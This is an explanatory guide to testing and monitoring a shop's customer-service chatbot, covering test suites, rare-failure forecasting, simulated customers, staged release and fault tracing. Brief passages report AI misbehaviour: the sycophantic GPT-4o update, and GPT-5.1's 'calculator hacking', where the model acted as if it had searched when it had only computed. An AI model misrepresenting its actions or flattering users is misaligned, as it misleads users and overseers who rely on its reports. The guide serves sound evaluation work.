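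Staff can also fit the prompt to the tests without meaning to. Suppose the assistant fails the test "Can you assemble the teak bench?" and an employee adds a line to the prompt saying the shop does not assemble teak benches. The assistant now passes the test, but it may still refer a customer who asks about a table to an invented firm.

Choosing the prompt with the highest score also rewards luck. Suppose the shop tries 20 versions of its prompt, and each version has a 92 percent chance of passing each of the 500 tests. The best of the 20 scores will average about 94.3 percent, although no version is better than the others. If the shop runs the winner again, its expected score is 92 percent.

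The usual protection is to keep some tests from the people who write the prompt. NIST announced a programme in July 2026 that tests AI models on data their developers can't see, because training on test data inflates scores, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. The shop could reserve 100 tests, run them only before a release and tell the prompt writers the score but not the questions. It would have to replace these tests from time to time, because repeatedly using the score to make decisions gradually fits the prompt to the tests, even if the writers never see them.

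### Faults that nobody has thought of

A reply can pass its test and still contain a serious fault. If a test checks only whether the assistant says the teak bench is out of stock, a reply that says so and then recommends Tarrow & Pell will pass. OpenAI had the same problem on a larger scale when it released the flattering GPT-4o update without a test for sycophancy.

GPT-5.1 introduced another fault that no existing test covered. The model sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for information, which Williams and colleagues call "calculator hacking". They later found that an automated review that searched regenerated conversations for new kinds of misbehaviour would have revealed the fault before release. This result is encouraging, but it concerns only one fault, which was fairly common.

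The same method later underestimated how common calculator hacking would be in GPT-5.4. It predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute most of the error to differences between their test system and the live one. At the actual rate, 500 random tests would have an 84 percent chance of missing the fault.

Testers of ordinary software have established methods for choosing inputs, such as dividing them into classes that the program should treat alike, then testing each class and the boundaries between them. Chishti and colleagues note that nobody has worked out an equivalent for natural-language prompts. They wrote their tests around failures they expected, and admit that this gives no principled guarantee of coverage.

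The shop can reduce this problem by having an employee read 50 passing replies without a checklist before each release. If the employee finds a new fault, staff should write a pass condition for it and apply that condition to the whole suite.

### Forecasting rare failures

A passed test can still provide information about rare failures, because some questions that pass were more likely to fail than others. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, measure this with the *elicitation probability*, the chance that a given question produces the unwanted behaviour. One run shows only whether the behaviour happened, so the probability has to be estimated from many runs or, for a specific piece of text, calculated from the model's token probabilities.

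Suppose the shop measures how likely each of 1,000 random questions is to produce a particular false promise. It finds that one question in 100 has at least a 0.01 percent chance of producing the promise, and one in 1,000 has at least a 1 percent chance. The method extrapolates this trend to rarer questions.

| How rare the question is | Chance of the false promise |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.01% (measured) |
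| 1 in 1,000 | 1% (measured) |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10% (forecast) |
| 1 in 100,000 | 32% (forecast) |

In this example, the base-10 logarithm of the probability halves with each step, from −4 to −2, −1 and −0.5. Among 40,000 conversations, the riskiest question would have about a 22 percent chance of producing the promise. Yet if the shop ran each of its 1,000 questions once, it would probably see no failures.

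Jones and colleagues find the trend by converting each probability p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p). They take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line:

log S(ψ) ≈ aψ + b

S(ψ) is the share of questions that score above ψ, and a and b are the fitted slope and intercept. For a deployment with n questions, setting S to 1/n and solving for ψ gives a score that is then converted back into a probability. Extreme value theory gives a reason to expect such a line for many distributions, but not all.

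A deployment can be likely to produce a failure even when every question carries little risk. If each of 40,000 questions had a 0.01 percent chance of causing a failure, the chance of at least one failure would be 98 percent. Jones and colleagues therefore forecast the probability that at least one reply in the deployment fails and the number of questions that exceed a chosen level of risk, as well as the risk of the riskiest question.

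They tested the method mainly on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances, using Claude 3 and 3.5 models. They used 900 questions to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 90,000, and 86 percent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the evaluation and deployment sizes in that experiment, the figure was 72 percent. Forecasts were too low 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. With a margin of a factor of ten, a forecast of 2 percent counts as a success if the true value is anywhere from 0.2 to 20 percent. That precision may be enough to decide whether a fault needs attention, but not to estimate how many refunds the shop will pay.

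The forecasts assume that the test questions and later questions come from the same source, and that the line continues beyond the test data. Because the forecasts depend on ten scores, a few unusual questions can change them considerably. Jones and colleagues did not test deployments more than 1,000 times larger than the test set, or changes in the kinds of questions users ask.

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, examine how these assumptions fail. If the later questions include a rare, risky kind that the test set lacks, the line describes only the common kinds and the forecast can be much too low. They tried the method on real user prompts labelled "toxic", forecasting the highest probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecasts were too low for all eleven models. At the shop, tests drawn only from website chat could cause the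 same error once the assistant starts answering the phone.

Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model so that its failures follow the line more closely. In their two main experiments, this reduced the squared forecast error by factors of 14 and about 60. They tested the method only on models with up to 8 billion parameters, and an operator who rents a hosted model usually can't retrain it this way.

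The method can also be expensive, because the shop has to run each question many times if the provider doesn't reveal token probabilities. Running 1,000 questions a hundred times each produces 100,000 replies, yet a question with a 0.1 percent chance of failure will usually not fail in any of its hundred runs. Jones and colleagues increased the number of runs to 500 for topics where too few questions had produced a failure. They suggest stopping early on questions that are unlikely to be among the riskiest. For most shops, the method is probably worthwhile only for a few serious faults, such as unsafe advice about an injury.

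### Would a large enough suite do?

A bigger suite would help with some faults. With 30,000 random conversations, the shop would have a 95 percent chance of catching a fault that affects four customers a month. At the 11 cents per conversation that Shah and Sáez de Ocáriz Borde paid for claim checking, this would cost about $3,300 for each version, plus the cost of the replies. The shop could afford that before a change of model, but probably not after every edit to the prompt.

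A test suite can cover a narrow task almost completely. Suppose the shop sells 300 products and a stock lookup has four possible results: in stock, sold out, discontinued or failed. That makes 1,200 combinations, and the shop can test them all. If the shop's program, not the assistant, writes the sentence about stock, the customer's wording can't change the figure, but the assistant may still look up the wrong product.

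A larger suite still misses faults that its pass conditions do not detect, and it does not cover products or questions that appear after staff write it. If the same three employees write 5,000 more tests, many will probably resemble the first 500. Randomly sampled conversations avoid that bias, but they reflect past customers and earlier versions of the assistant.

Searching deliberately for failures is more efficient than random testing, but it usually doesn't reveal how common they are. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes a method meant to both find failures and estimate their probability. It finds prompts that produce fairly severe behaviour, searches for similar prompts that produce worse behaviour, and tracks how rare each step is. If three successive steps each keep the worst tenth, the final group has a probability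 of 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in 1,000. The method could estimate the probability of extremely long replies with as few as 200 evaluations. But the prompts were artificial strings of tokens, and Eshra and colleagues caution that the probabilities don't estimate how often real users would see the behaviour.

The right size for a test suite also depends on how many people use the assistant. A fault that occurs once in 10 million conversations has about a 10 percent chance of appearing in a test of one million. At 40,000 conversations a month, the furniture shop would see it about once every 21 years. A platform vendor that runs the same assistant for 1,000 such shops would see it about four times a month, so the vendor has much more reason to look for it.

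## Simulated customers, staged release and monitoring of live conversations

The fixed tests cover only questions that the furniture shop's staff have already thought of. Before releasing a new version of the chatbot, the shop can also test it on past conversations and with a program that plays the customer. It then has to release the version to a few real customers first, and keep checking it once everyone has it.

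### Building a simulated customer

A simulated customer is a language model that plays a customer from a written scenario. The shop's scenario might read: "You want a teak bench by Saturday. You would accept acacia. You can't assemble furniture. You are in a hurry." The model writes an opening message and then responds to the assistant's replies, which can expose errors that a single-question test would miss. For example, if the assistant wrongly says that the bench is available, the customer may ask to reserve one, and the assistant may then falsely claim to have reserved it.

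Before the conversation starts, Shah and Sáez de Ocáriz Borde fix only what they need to check the results, and leave the rest of the exchange open. One number determines the customer's shopping list, the difficulty and six personality traits, including how readily they commit and how well they type. At difficulty 7 out of 10, the customer has a 70 percent chance of withholding each optional hint about size, colour or budget. After every reply, the simulator rates the customer's frustration, and frustrated customers write shorter messages and leave sooner.

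Scenarios can also come from real conversations. *Inside DoorDash's one-click simulation and evaluation platform for support chatbots* (Gong and Bamba, 2026) describes how the delivery company turns each support transcript into one scenario. A model extracts the customer's story, temperament and type of problem, and the simulated customer opens with a message based on real ones. The chatbot's tool calls go to a substitute service, which often returns data from the original delivery with the dates or status changed to suit the test. A label on each simulated conversation keeps its requests away from live systems.

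DoorDash can run more than 200 such conversations in under five minutes. In an earlier account, *A simulation and evaluation flywheel to develop LLM chatbots at scale*, Warne, Gong and colleagues (2026) explain how the company used them to repair a fault. Employees who read early conversations noticed that the chatbot misread data fields and suggested policies that didn't exist. They suspected that its input held too many raw records. They wrote a pass-or-fail check for the fault, compared its results with human verdicts, and tried dozens of ways to summarise the records. Hallucinations in the simulations fell by 90 percent. The company says the improvement carried over to live conversations but gives no figure for them.

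Simulated customers find more faults when they probe for them. *Automated Evaluation of Multi-Turn Dialogues in In-Car Conversational Assistants* (2026) compared ordinary simulated users with ones that followed probing strategies, across six models. It counted 2,394 different failing conversations among 2,895 with the strategies, and 1,084 among 5,655 without them. The shop should use probing customers to find faults and ordinary ones to compare versions, because the failure rate of over 80 percent with probing customers is a poor estimate of how often real customers will encounter failures.

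### PRISM

*PRISM* (Chaitanya and Gundakaram, 2026) describes how Yellow.ai, which supplies chatbots to businesses, tests them every day. A model writes test conversations from a plain-language list of requirements. Each test includes the customer's messages, the conditions for a pass and the results the tools should return. The system sends the messages one at a time to a copy of the chatbot, and GPT-4.1 judges the transcript and the tool log.

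When a test fails, a model searches the prompt for the part responsible and rewrites only that part. In early trials it rewrote the whole prompt, which often caused tests that had passed to fail. Before any repairs, the most common failures were skipping a required tool call (34 percent) and jumping to the last step of a procedure (28 percent).

Chaitanya and Gundakaram ran PRISM daily on 35 business chatbots for 21 days, a total of 735 runs. Every test passed in 728 of them. The other seven runs, spread over four chatbots, had failures, and PRISM repaired the prompt within a day each time. They call this "99% production reliability", but the figure is the share of test runs without a failure, so it doesn't show what share of customers got a correct answer.

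Real changes in the model may not have caused all seven alarms, either. The 735 runs contained about 38,000 tests, at an average of 52 per chatbot. If each bad run had one failed test, a random failure rate of one in 5,500 would explain all seven. The system sets the temperature to 0 for these runs, but hosted models can still vary at that setting. Rerunning the failed test twenty times before editing the prompt would show whether there was anything to repair.

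The paper also reports that 34 of the 35 chatbots (97 percent) passed all their tests during authoring, which is hard to reconcile with these results. The one chatbot that never did should have failed on all 21 days.

The customers in PRISM follow a script, so they can't react to an unexpected reply. The tools always return the results the test prescribes, and Chaitanya and Gundakaram acknowledge that this leaves out intermittent failures unless somebody writes them in. PRISM is therefore closest to a fixed test suite that runs daily and covers whole conversations. It would mainly help the furniture shop by giving early warning of a change on the provider's servers, as long as the change affected something in the suite.

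### Easier than people

A simulated customer that reacts has a different weakness, because its own behaviour affects the score. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o as the assistant on 115 retail tasks from τ-bench, the test of customer-service agents, and changed only the model that played the customer. The assistant succeeded on 67.0 percent of tasks when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and on 75.9 percent when Sonnet 4.5 did. A shop that upgraded its simulator and its assistant at the same time could mistake such a difference for an improvement in the assistant.

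Seshadri and colleagues also had people play the customers in 18 of these tasks. They chose three tasks from each of six success levels, ranging from tasks the assistant never completed with a simulated customer to tasks it always completed, so its average success with simulated customers was 50 percent by design. With participants in the United States it was 45.2 percent, which looks like reasonable agreement.

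The average understates the errors, which go in both directions. On tasks with a 60 percent success rate in simulation, the assistant succeeded 39.0 percent of the time with people. On tasks it had never completed in simulation, it succeeded 30.8 percent of the time. The way the researchers chose the tasks can't explain the first gap, but it probably explains part of the second, since an assistant that fails a task five times out of five will sometimes succeed on a sixth attempt.

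The assistant also did worse with some groups, succeeding 50.6 percent of the time with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4 percent with speakers of African American Vernacular English. The simulated customers represented the second group less accurately, so a shop that tests only with simulated customers could miss such a difference.

A larger study, *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026), compared 451 people with 31 simulators on 165 τ-bench tasks. The assistant, GPT-5.2, succeeded 63.6 percent of the time with people and more often with most general-purpose simulators, up to 77.8 percent.

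This may be because GPT-4o, playing the customer, wrote differently from people. In the transcripts, only 1 percent of its messages were short, compared with 29 percent of people's, and 49 percent were polite, compared with 15 percent of people's. Simulated customers also tended to supply names, email addresses and order numbers before the assistant asked. At the shop, a simulated customer might open with the size of the bench, the postcode and the latest delivery date, whereas a real one might write "bench still available?" and the assistant would have to find out which bench.

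The simulated customer was just as patient in a sample conversation that Gong and Bamba published. The customer chose an $18 refund to the original payment method, but the chatbot issued $18 in credits, admitted the mistake and said it couldn't reverse it. The customer thanked it for explaining and asked whether the credits covered takeaway orders. Many people would have demanded to speak to an employee at that point, which would have tested how the chatbot handles an angry customer.

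DoorDash's own comparison is more favourable to simulation. For questions about order status, the chatbot passed 46 percent of 302 simulated conversations and 44 percent of 175 live ones to an employee. With samples this small, though, the true rates could differ by as much as 11 percentage points. The chatbot could also pass on simulated and live conversations at the same rate for different reasons. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) criticises tests that compare only such outcomes, and recommends comparing how simulated and real users behave, including what they ask for and how they respond to the chatbot's replies.

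Telling a simulator to behave more like a person doesn't reliably help. When Zhou and colleagues gave GPT-5-mini instructions based on their findings and tried it on 50 tasks, some habits became more human, but its overall score for similarity to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100. People scored 92.7 when compared with one another. The participants were paid to play a role, so customers whose bench has actually broken may differ from the simulators even more.

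The shop can check its simulator with the two methods in *Evaluating Customer Simulators* (2026). In the first, the simulator receives a real conversation up to some point and writes the customer's next message, which staff compare with what the customer wrote. In the second, it holds a whole conversation with the assistant. The second method reveals more defects, but if a conversation is odd, the assistant may be at fault rather than the simulator, a confusion the first method avoids.

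Simulated customers are still useful for comparing two versions of an assistant if the shop keeps the simulator's model and instructions the same. Zhou and colleagues recommend a broad comparison with simulators, then a smaller one with people that includes both easy and hard tasks. The shop might simulate 200 scenarios and ask ten people to act out five scenarios each with both versions. If the two comparisons produce different winners, the shop should trust the result from people and read the transcripts to find out why the results differ.

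Staff should also read failed simulations before changing the assistant. Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failures with simulated customers and 45 with people. The assistant alone was responsible for 49 percent of the failures with simulated customers and 24 percent of those with people. With people, the more common cause was that the customer misunderstood or left out something. A shop that relied on simulation would probably spend too much time improving the assistant's execution and too little helping confused customers.

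### Replaying past conversations

Real conversations contain vague openings and sudden changes of subject that simulators tend to omit. The shop can replay these conversations through a new version of the chatbot but, as in a scripted test, the customer's next recorded message may not fit the new reply.

Suppose the old version wrongly told a customer that the teak bench was in stock, and the customer wrote, "Great, can you hold one for me?" The new version correctly says the bench is sold out. If the test sends the recorded message anyway, the assistant has to answer a customer who seems not to have read its reply. It may apologise again or give a confused reply, and a judge may mark it down because it corrected the original error. *Dialogue Evaluation with Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) calls this "context mismatch" and warns that scores from such conversations can mislead.

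*TurnFlow* (2026) tested models on long conversations and found that they had a lower pass rate with a replayed, fixed set of user messages (35.0 percent) than with a simulated user that reacted to their replies. The pass rate was 7 points higher with a user that supplied each prescribed fact on schedule than with the reactive one. *AMemGym* (2026) tested systems that store notes about users and found that their ranking changed when the test used conversations recorded with another model. Such recordings were more reliable for comparing language models without these systems, though there were exceptions.

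One solution is to replay the customer's goal instead of their exact words. Shopify does this for Sidekick, its assistant for merchants. According to Shopify's *Building Production Ready Agentic Systems*, a model takes the goals of real conversations and pursues them with each candidate version, and Shopify uses the results to choose between them. This avoids the mismatch but brings back the weaknesses of simulated customers.

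Another is to have the new version write only the next reply, as OpenAI did for its ChatGPT predictions. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) analyses about 1.3 million conversations from four releases. Half of its predictions of how often a kind of misbehaviour would occur were within a factor of 1.5 of the rate later measured. OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure anything rarer than one message in 200,000. The furniture shop has 40,000 conversations a month, and that number limits what it can measure.

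The largest errors came from differences between the test system and the live one. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues separated these from errors caused by using an older model's conversations. With a perfect copy of the live system, the worst prediction would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The shop can look for the same problem by replaying last month's conversations through the version that was live then. If the replay produces 1 percent false stock claims and the live conversations had 3 percent, the shop should repair the test system before using it to judge a new version.

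Tools are the hardest part to copy. A new version may look up something the old one didn't, in which case the recording has no result to return. Letting an unreleased version use the live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to prevent. In a trial with about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI's own staff, another model wrote the tool results, using the original session, the files as they had been at the time, earlier tool results and read-only connections. A model comparing real and simulated sessions mistook the simulated one for the real one 49.5 percent of the time, almost the same as guessing, compared with 11.6 percent when the simulating model didn't have these resources. The shop's task is easier because a dated copy of the stock record can supply the results of most lookups.

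The shop can also combine replay with simulation. *Efficient Agent Evaluation via Diversity-Guided User Simulation* (2026) reuses the opening of a conversation, which often consists of greetings and identity checks, and starts several different continuations from an important turn. For example, ten simulated customers could take over just after the assistant says the bench is sold out. One might ask about acacia, another might ask about assembly, and a third might insist that the website lists the bench as in stock.

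### From a shadow run to a full release

In a *shadow run*, the new version receives copies of live messages and writes replies that no customer sees. The customer keeps talking to the old version, so only the next reply is comparable, as in OpenAI's replays. A shadow run tests the new version with today's questions, today's stock and a stock system that slows down on Saturdays. The shop must give the new version read-only tools, or it could reserve a second bench for every customer. The shop also pays for two replies to each message.

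A *staged release* gives the new version to a small share of customers, then to more if the measurements stay acceptable. The shop should keep each customer on one version, because switching mid-conversation would mix the two. It should also measure the old version over the same days for comparison.

According to Gong and Bamba, DoorDash used to rely on this step, often giving a change to 1 percent of users and having employees read the transcripts. That became too slow as the company made more changes, and rare problems were hard to test systematically. One percent of DoorDash's traffic produced 175 conversations about order status in seven hours. The furniture shop would need about 13 days to collect as many conversations from 1 percent of its customers.

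A 5 percent share gives the shop 2,000 conversations a month. If a fault occurs in 0.1 percent of conversations, it should expect two cases in that time, and there is a 14 percent chance that it sees none:

(1 − 0.001)²⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.14

The shop needs about 3,000 conversations, or 45 days, for a 95 percent chance of at least one case. The table gives the waiting time for other shares, assuming a 30-day month.

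| Share of customers | Conversations a day | Wait for a 1% fault | Wait for a 0.1% fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 67 | 4.5 days | 45 days |
| 20% | 267 | 1.1 days | 11 days |
| 50% | 667 | 11 hours | 4.5 days |
| 100% | 1,333 | 5 hours | 2.2 days |

These times apply only if the shop recognises every case. If employees read only 200 of the 2,000 conversations, they have an 18 percent chance of finding even one case of the rarer fault in a month. A single case also doesn't prove that the new version is worse, since the old one may have had the same fault.

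Releasing a new version to a small share of conversations protects customers mainly against common faults. If the new version gives a wrong answer in a quarter of conversations and the shop takes three days to notice and withdraw it, about 50 customers get a wrong answer at a 5 percent release, compared with about 1,000 at 100 percent. A fault that affects 0.1 percent of conversations would appear only about three times in 45 days at 5 percent, and waiting that long delays every improvement in the new version. It is usually better to stay at 5 percent for a week or two, then widen the release and use live monitoring to look for rare faults.

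The waiting period must also be long enough for complaints about missed deliveries to arrive. Two weeks would cover two weekends and most of these complaints.

The shop should write down its rollback rule before the release, when nobody yet has a reason to defend the new version. For a severe fault, such as sending an injured customer to an invented phone number, one confirmed case should be enough to trigger a rollback. More common faults need a numerical threshold. For example, if the old version makes a false stock claim in 1 percent of conversations, the shop would expect three such claims in the first 300 conversations, and it could decide to withdraw the new version if it finds eight.

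If the new version is no worse than the old one, it has about a 1 percent chance of reaching eight cases. If its rate is 4 percent, the chance is about 91 percent. If its rate has doubled, the chance is about one in four, so a pass under this rule doesn't rule out a moderate decline. Because the count can only rise, the shop can check it every day and withdraw the version at the eighth case without increasing the risk of a false alarm.

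Rolling back means restoring everything that changed, including the prompt, the model version, the tool descriptions and the copied web pages. Staff should rehearse the rollback once before the release. They should also check the old model's retirement date, since the shop can't return to a model that the provider has switched off.

### Watching live conversations

After the full release, the shop needs several sources of information, because each misses faults that another can find.

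| Source | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed questions, asked every day | Changes on the provider's or vendor's side | Anything outside the questions |
| Random conversations, read by employees | Faults that nobody has defined | Most rare faults |
| Automatic claim and referral checks | False stock figures, unapproved destinations | Tone, omissions and errors in the stock record itself |
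| Complaints and repeat contacts | Harm that the customer noticed | Customers who give up, or don't yet know |

The daily questions should use a frozen stock record and the same route to the model that customers use. The shop can then compare the answers with the results of the live checks. If the daily answers get worse although the shop has changed nothing, the cause is probably on the provider's side. If the daily answers hold steady while false claims to customers increase, the shop should check its own data or look for a change in what customers ask. After its server faults in 2025, Anthropic promised to test its live systems continuously, but the shop's own questions also test its prompt and route.

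People reading conversations can notice a fault before anybody has written a check for it. Warne and colleagues still rely on manual review to find new problems, then write an automatic check for each. If the shop's employees read 200 random conversations a month, they have an 87 percent chance of seeing a fault that affects 1 percent of conversations. They should also read extra conversations that contain a referral, a refund or a repeated question, but leave those extras out when they estimate how common a fault is.

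Complaints arrive late and come from only some of the customers affected. If 400 people read a false stock claim and one in 20 complains, the shop hears from 20, most of them after the promised delivery day. Repeat contacts within three days are a somewhat faster signal. The shop should compare them with the usual rate for the same kind of request, because customers also write twice for other reasons, such as a late delivery.

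### Looking every day

Frequent checks produce false alarms. Suppose the shop compares one daily measurement with its baseline and raises an alarm whenever chance alone would produce such a bad result less than 5 percent of the time. If nothing changes for 30 days, the probability of at least one alarm is

1 − 0.95³⁰ ≈ 0.79

With six measurements a day, the shop should expect nine false alarms a month. Employees who repeatedly investigate alarms and find nothing will probably start ignoring them.

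A stricter threshold reduces the number of alarms but makes real faults harder to detect. A better method for the daily questions is for the shop to rerun them after an alarm with several times as many repetitions, and to investigate only if the second result would occur by chance less than 1 percent of the time. For one measurement, this lowers the probability of a false alarm over 30 days from 79 percent to about 1.5 percent. If each stage detects a real fault 80 percent of the time, the two together detect it 64 percent of the time on a given day, and the shop has another chance to detect a lasting fault the next day.

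That calculation assumes ordinary variation comes only from random sampling. Live conversations also change with the season, the weather and the shop's advertising, so the shop should set thresholds for live measurements from several months of its own weekly figures. It should also compare each month with the baseline, because a slow decline may never trigger an alarm on any single day. Badagi and colleagues regard one good run as weak evidence and a steady record over weeks as strong evidence.

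### Privacy

Customers tell the assistant their names, addresses and sometimes their injuries, and most don't expect an employee to read the conversation. OpenAI replayed conversations only from people who let it use their data to improve its models. It removed identifying details automatically before the analysis and published only overall rates. Williams and colleagues also left out temporary chats, business customers and conversations with attached files, so their figures best describe the remaining users.

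The furniture shop would face the same trade-off. If customers who object to review ask different questions from other customers, its sample will miss some faults. Removing personal details can also hide the cause of a fault. For example, if the assistant gives wrong delivery dates for islands, reviewers won't see the pattern in transcripts without postcodes. The shop could replace each postcode with another from the same delivery zone.

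Automatic checks can run on every conversation without an employee reading it, though if another company hosts the judge model, that company still receives the text. The shop can limit access to full transcripts to a few trained employees and record who opens them. It also has to choose how long to keep them. If it deletes them after 14 days, it can't trace a complaint about a bench that was due in three weeks.

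Outside auditors have even less access. OpenAI notes that AI companies usually can't share private conversations with independent researchers. An auditor hired by the shop may have to work with simulated customers, or with conversations that the shop has selected and edited.

### Tracing the teak-bench fault

Suppose that on Monday the shop made the system prompt friendlier, moved to a new model, refreshed its copies of the product pages, and added "the latest product information" to the description of the page search. On Saturday a customer complains that the assistant promised a teak bench by Friday.

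Any of the four changes could be responsible. Drawing on their work at Dropbox, Kulkarni, Bhatawdekar and Garcia (2025) warn in *A practical blueprint for evaluating conversational AI at scale* that a small change to any stage can turn a correct answer into a hallucination.

Staff start with the saved record of the conversation, including the model's full input and every tool call. The record shows that the assistant searched the product pages and found one with a promise of two-day delivery, but never called the stock lookup.

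Staff must next find the step where the conversation went wrong. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes "mock replay", which reruns a recorded case with the saved tool results under a different model or prompt. Staff give the assistant the saved product page and have it write the final reply 100 times with each model. It promises the bench 96 times with the new model and 95 times with the old one. Both models follow the page, so the fault must lie earlier, in the choice of tool.

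Saved results are not enough to test that choice, because a rerun may call the stock lookup, for which no result was saved. Staff therefore connect the assistant to a copy of the stock record from the day of the conversation. They rerun the case starting from the customer's question, 100 times with the current setup and 100 times for each change, with only that change reversed.

| Setup | False promises in 100 runs |
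|---|---|
| Everything new | 30 |
| Old prompt, the rest new | 28 |
| Old product pages, the rest new | 31 |
| Old model, the rest new | 12 |
| Old tool description, the rest new | 4 |
| Everything old | 2 |

An employee who reran the case only once could blame the wrong change. With a failure rate of 30 percent, an edit that had no effect on the fault would appear to fix it 70 percent of the time. If the fault were still present, five correct answers in a row would occur 17 percent of the time.

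With 100 runs each, the differences between 28, 30 and 31 could easily be due to chance, so the new prompt and the refreshed pages are unlikely to be important causes. Restoring the old tool description removes most of the false promises, and restoring the old model removes more than half. To see how the two interact, staff also start from the old setup and add one new part at a time. The new description alone produces 12 false promises and the new model alone 4. If the effects added up, the two together would produce about 14, but the current setup produces 30. The phrase "the latest product information" evidently influences the new model more than it did the old one.

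Sometimes a saved case doesn't fail again when it is rerun. If 100 reruns produce no false promise, the true rate for that input could still be as high as 3 percent, or the original failure may have depended on a timeout or a fault on the provider's servers. The shop can't return those servers to their earlier state, but it can check whether its daily questions also went wrong at the time and whether other complaints date from the same hours.

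In this case, the shop removes the misleading phrase, but the chatbot still makes about 4 false promises in 100 runs. The shop then has its program require a successful stock lookup before the chatbot says anything about availability, and another 100 runs produce no false promises.

Staff add the customer's question to the fixed suite with the old product page and a stock record that shows no benches. A reply passes only if the assistant looked up the stock and reported it correctly, since Badagi and colleagues warn that an assistant that gets the right answer by the wrong method may not get it right the next time. Ten runs have a less than 3 percent chance of missing a fault this common. Staff also add a version with the bench in stock, to catch any later edit that makes the assistant tell every customer it has sold out.
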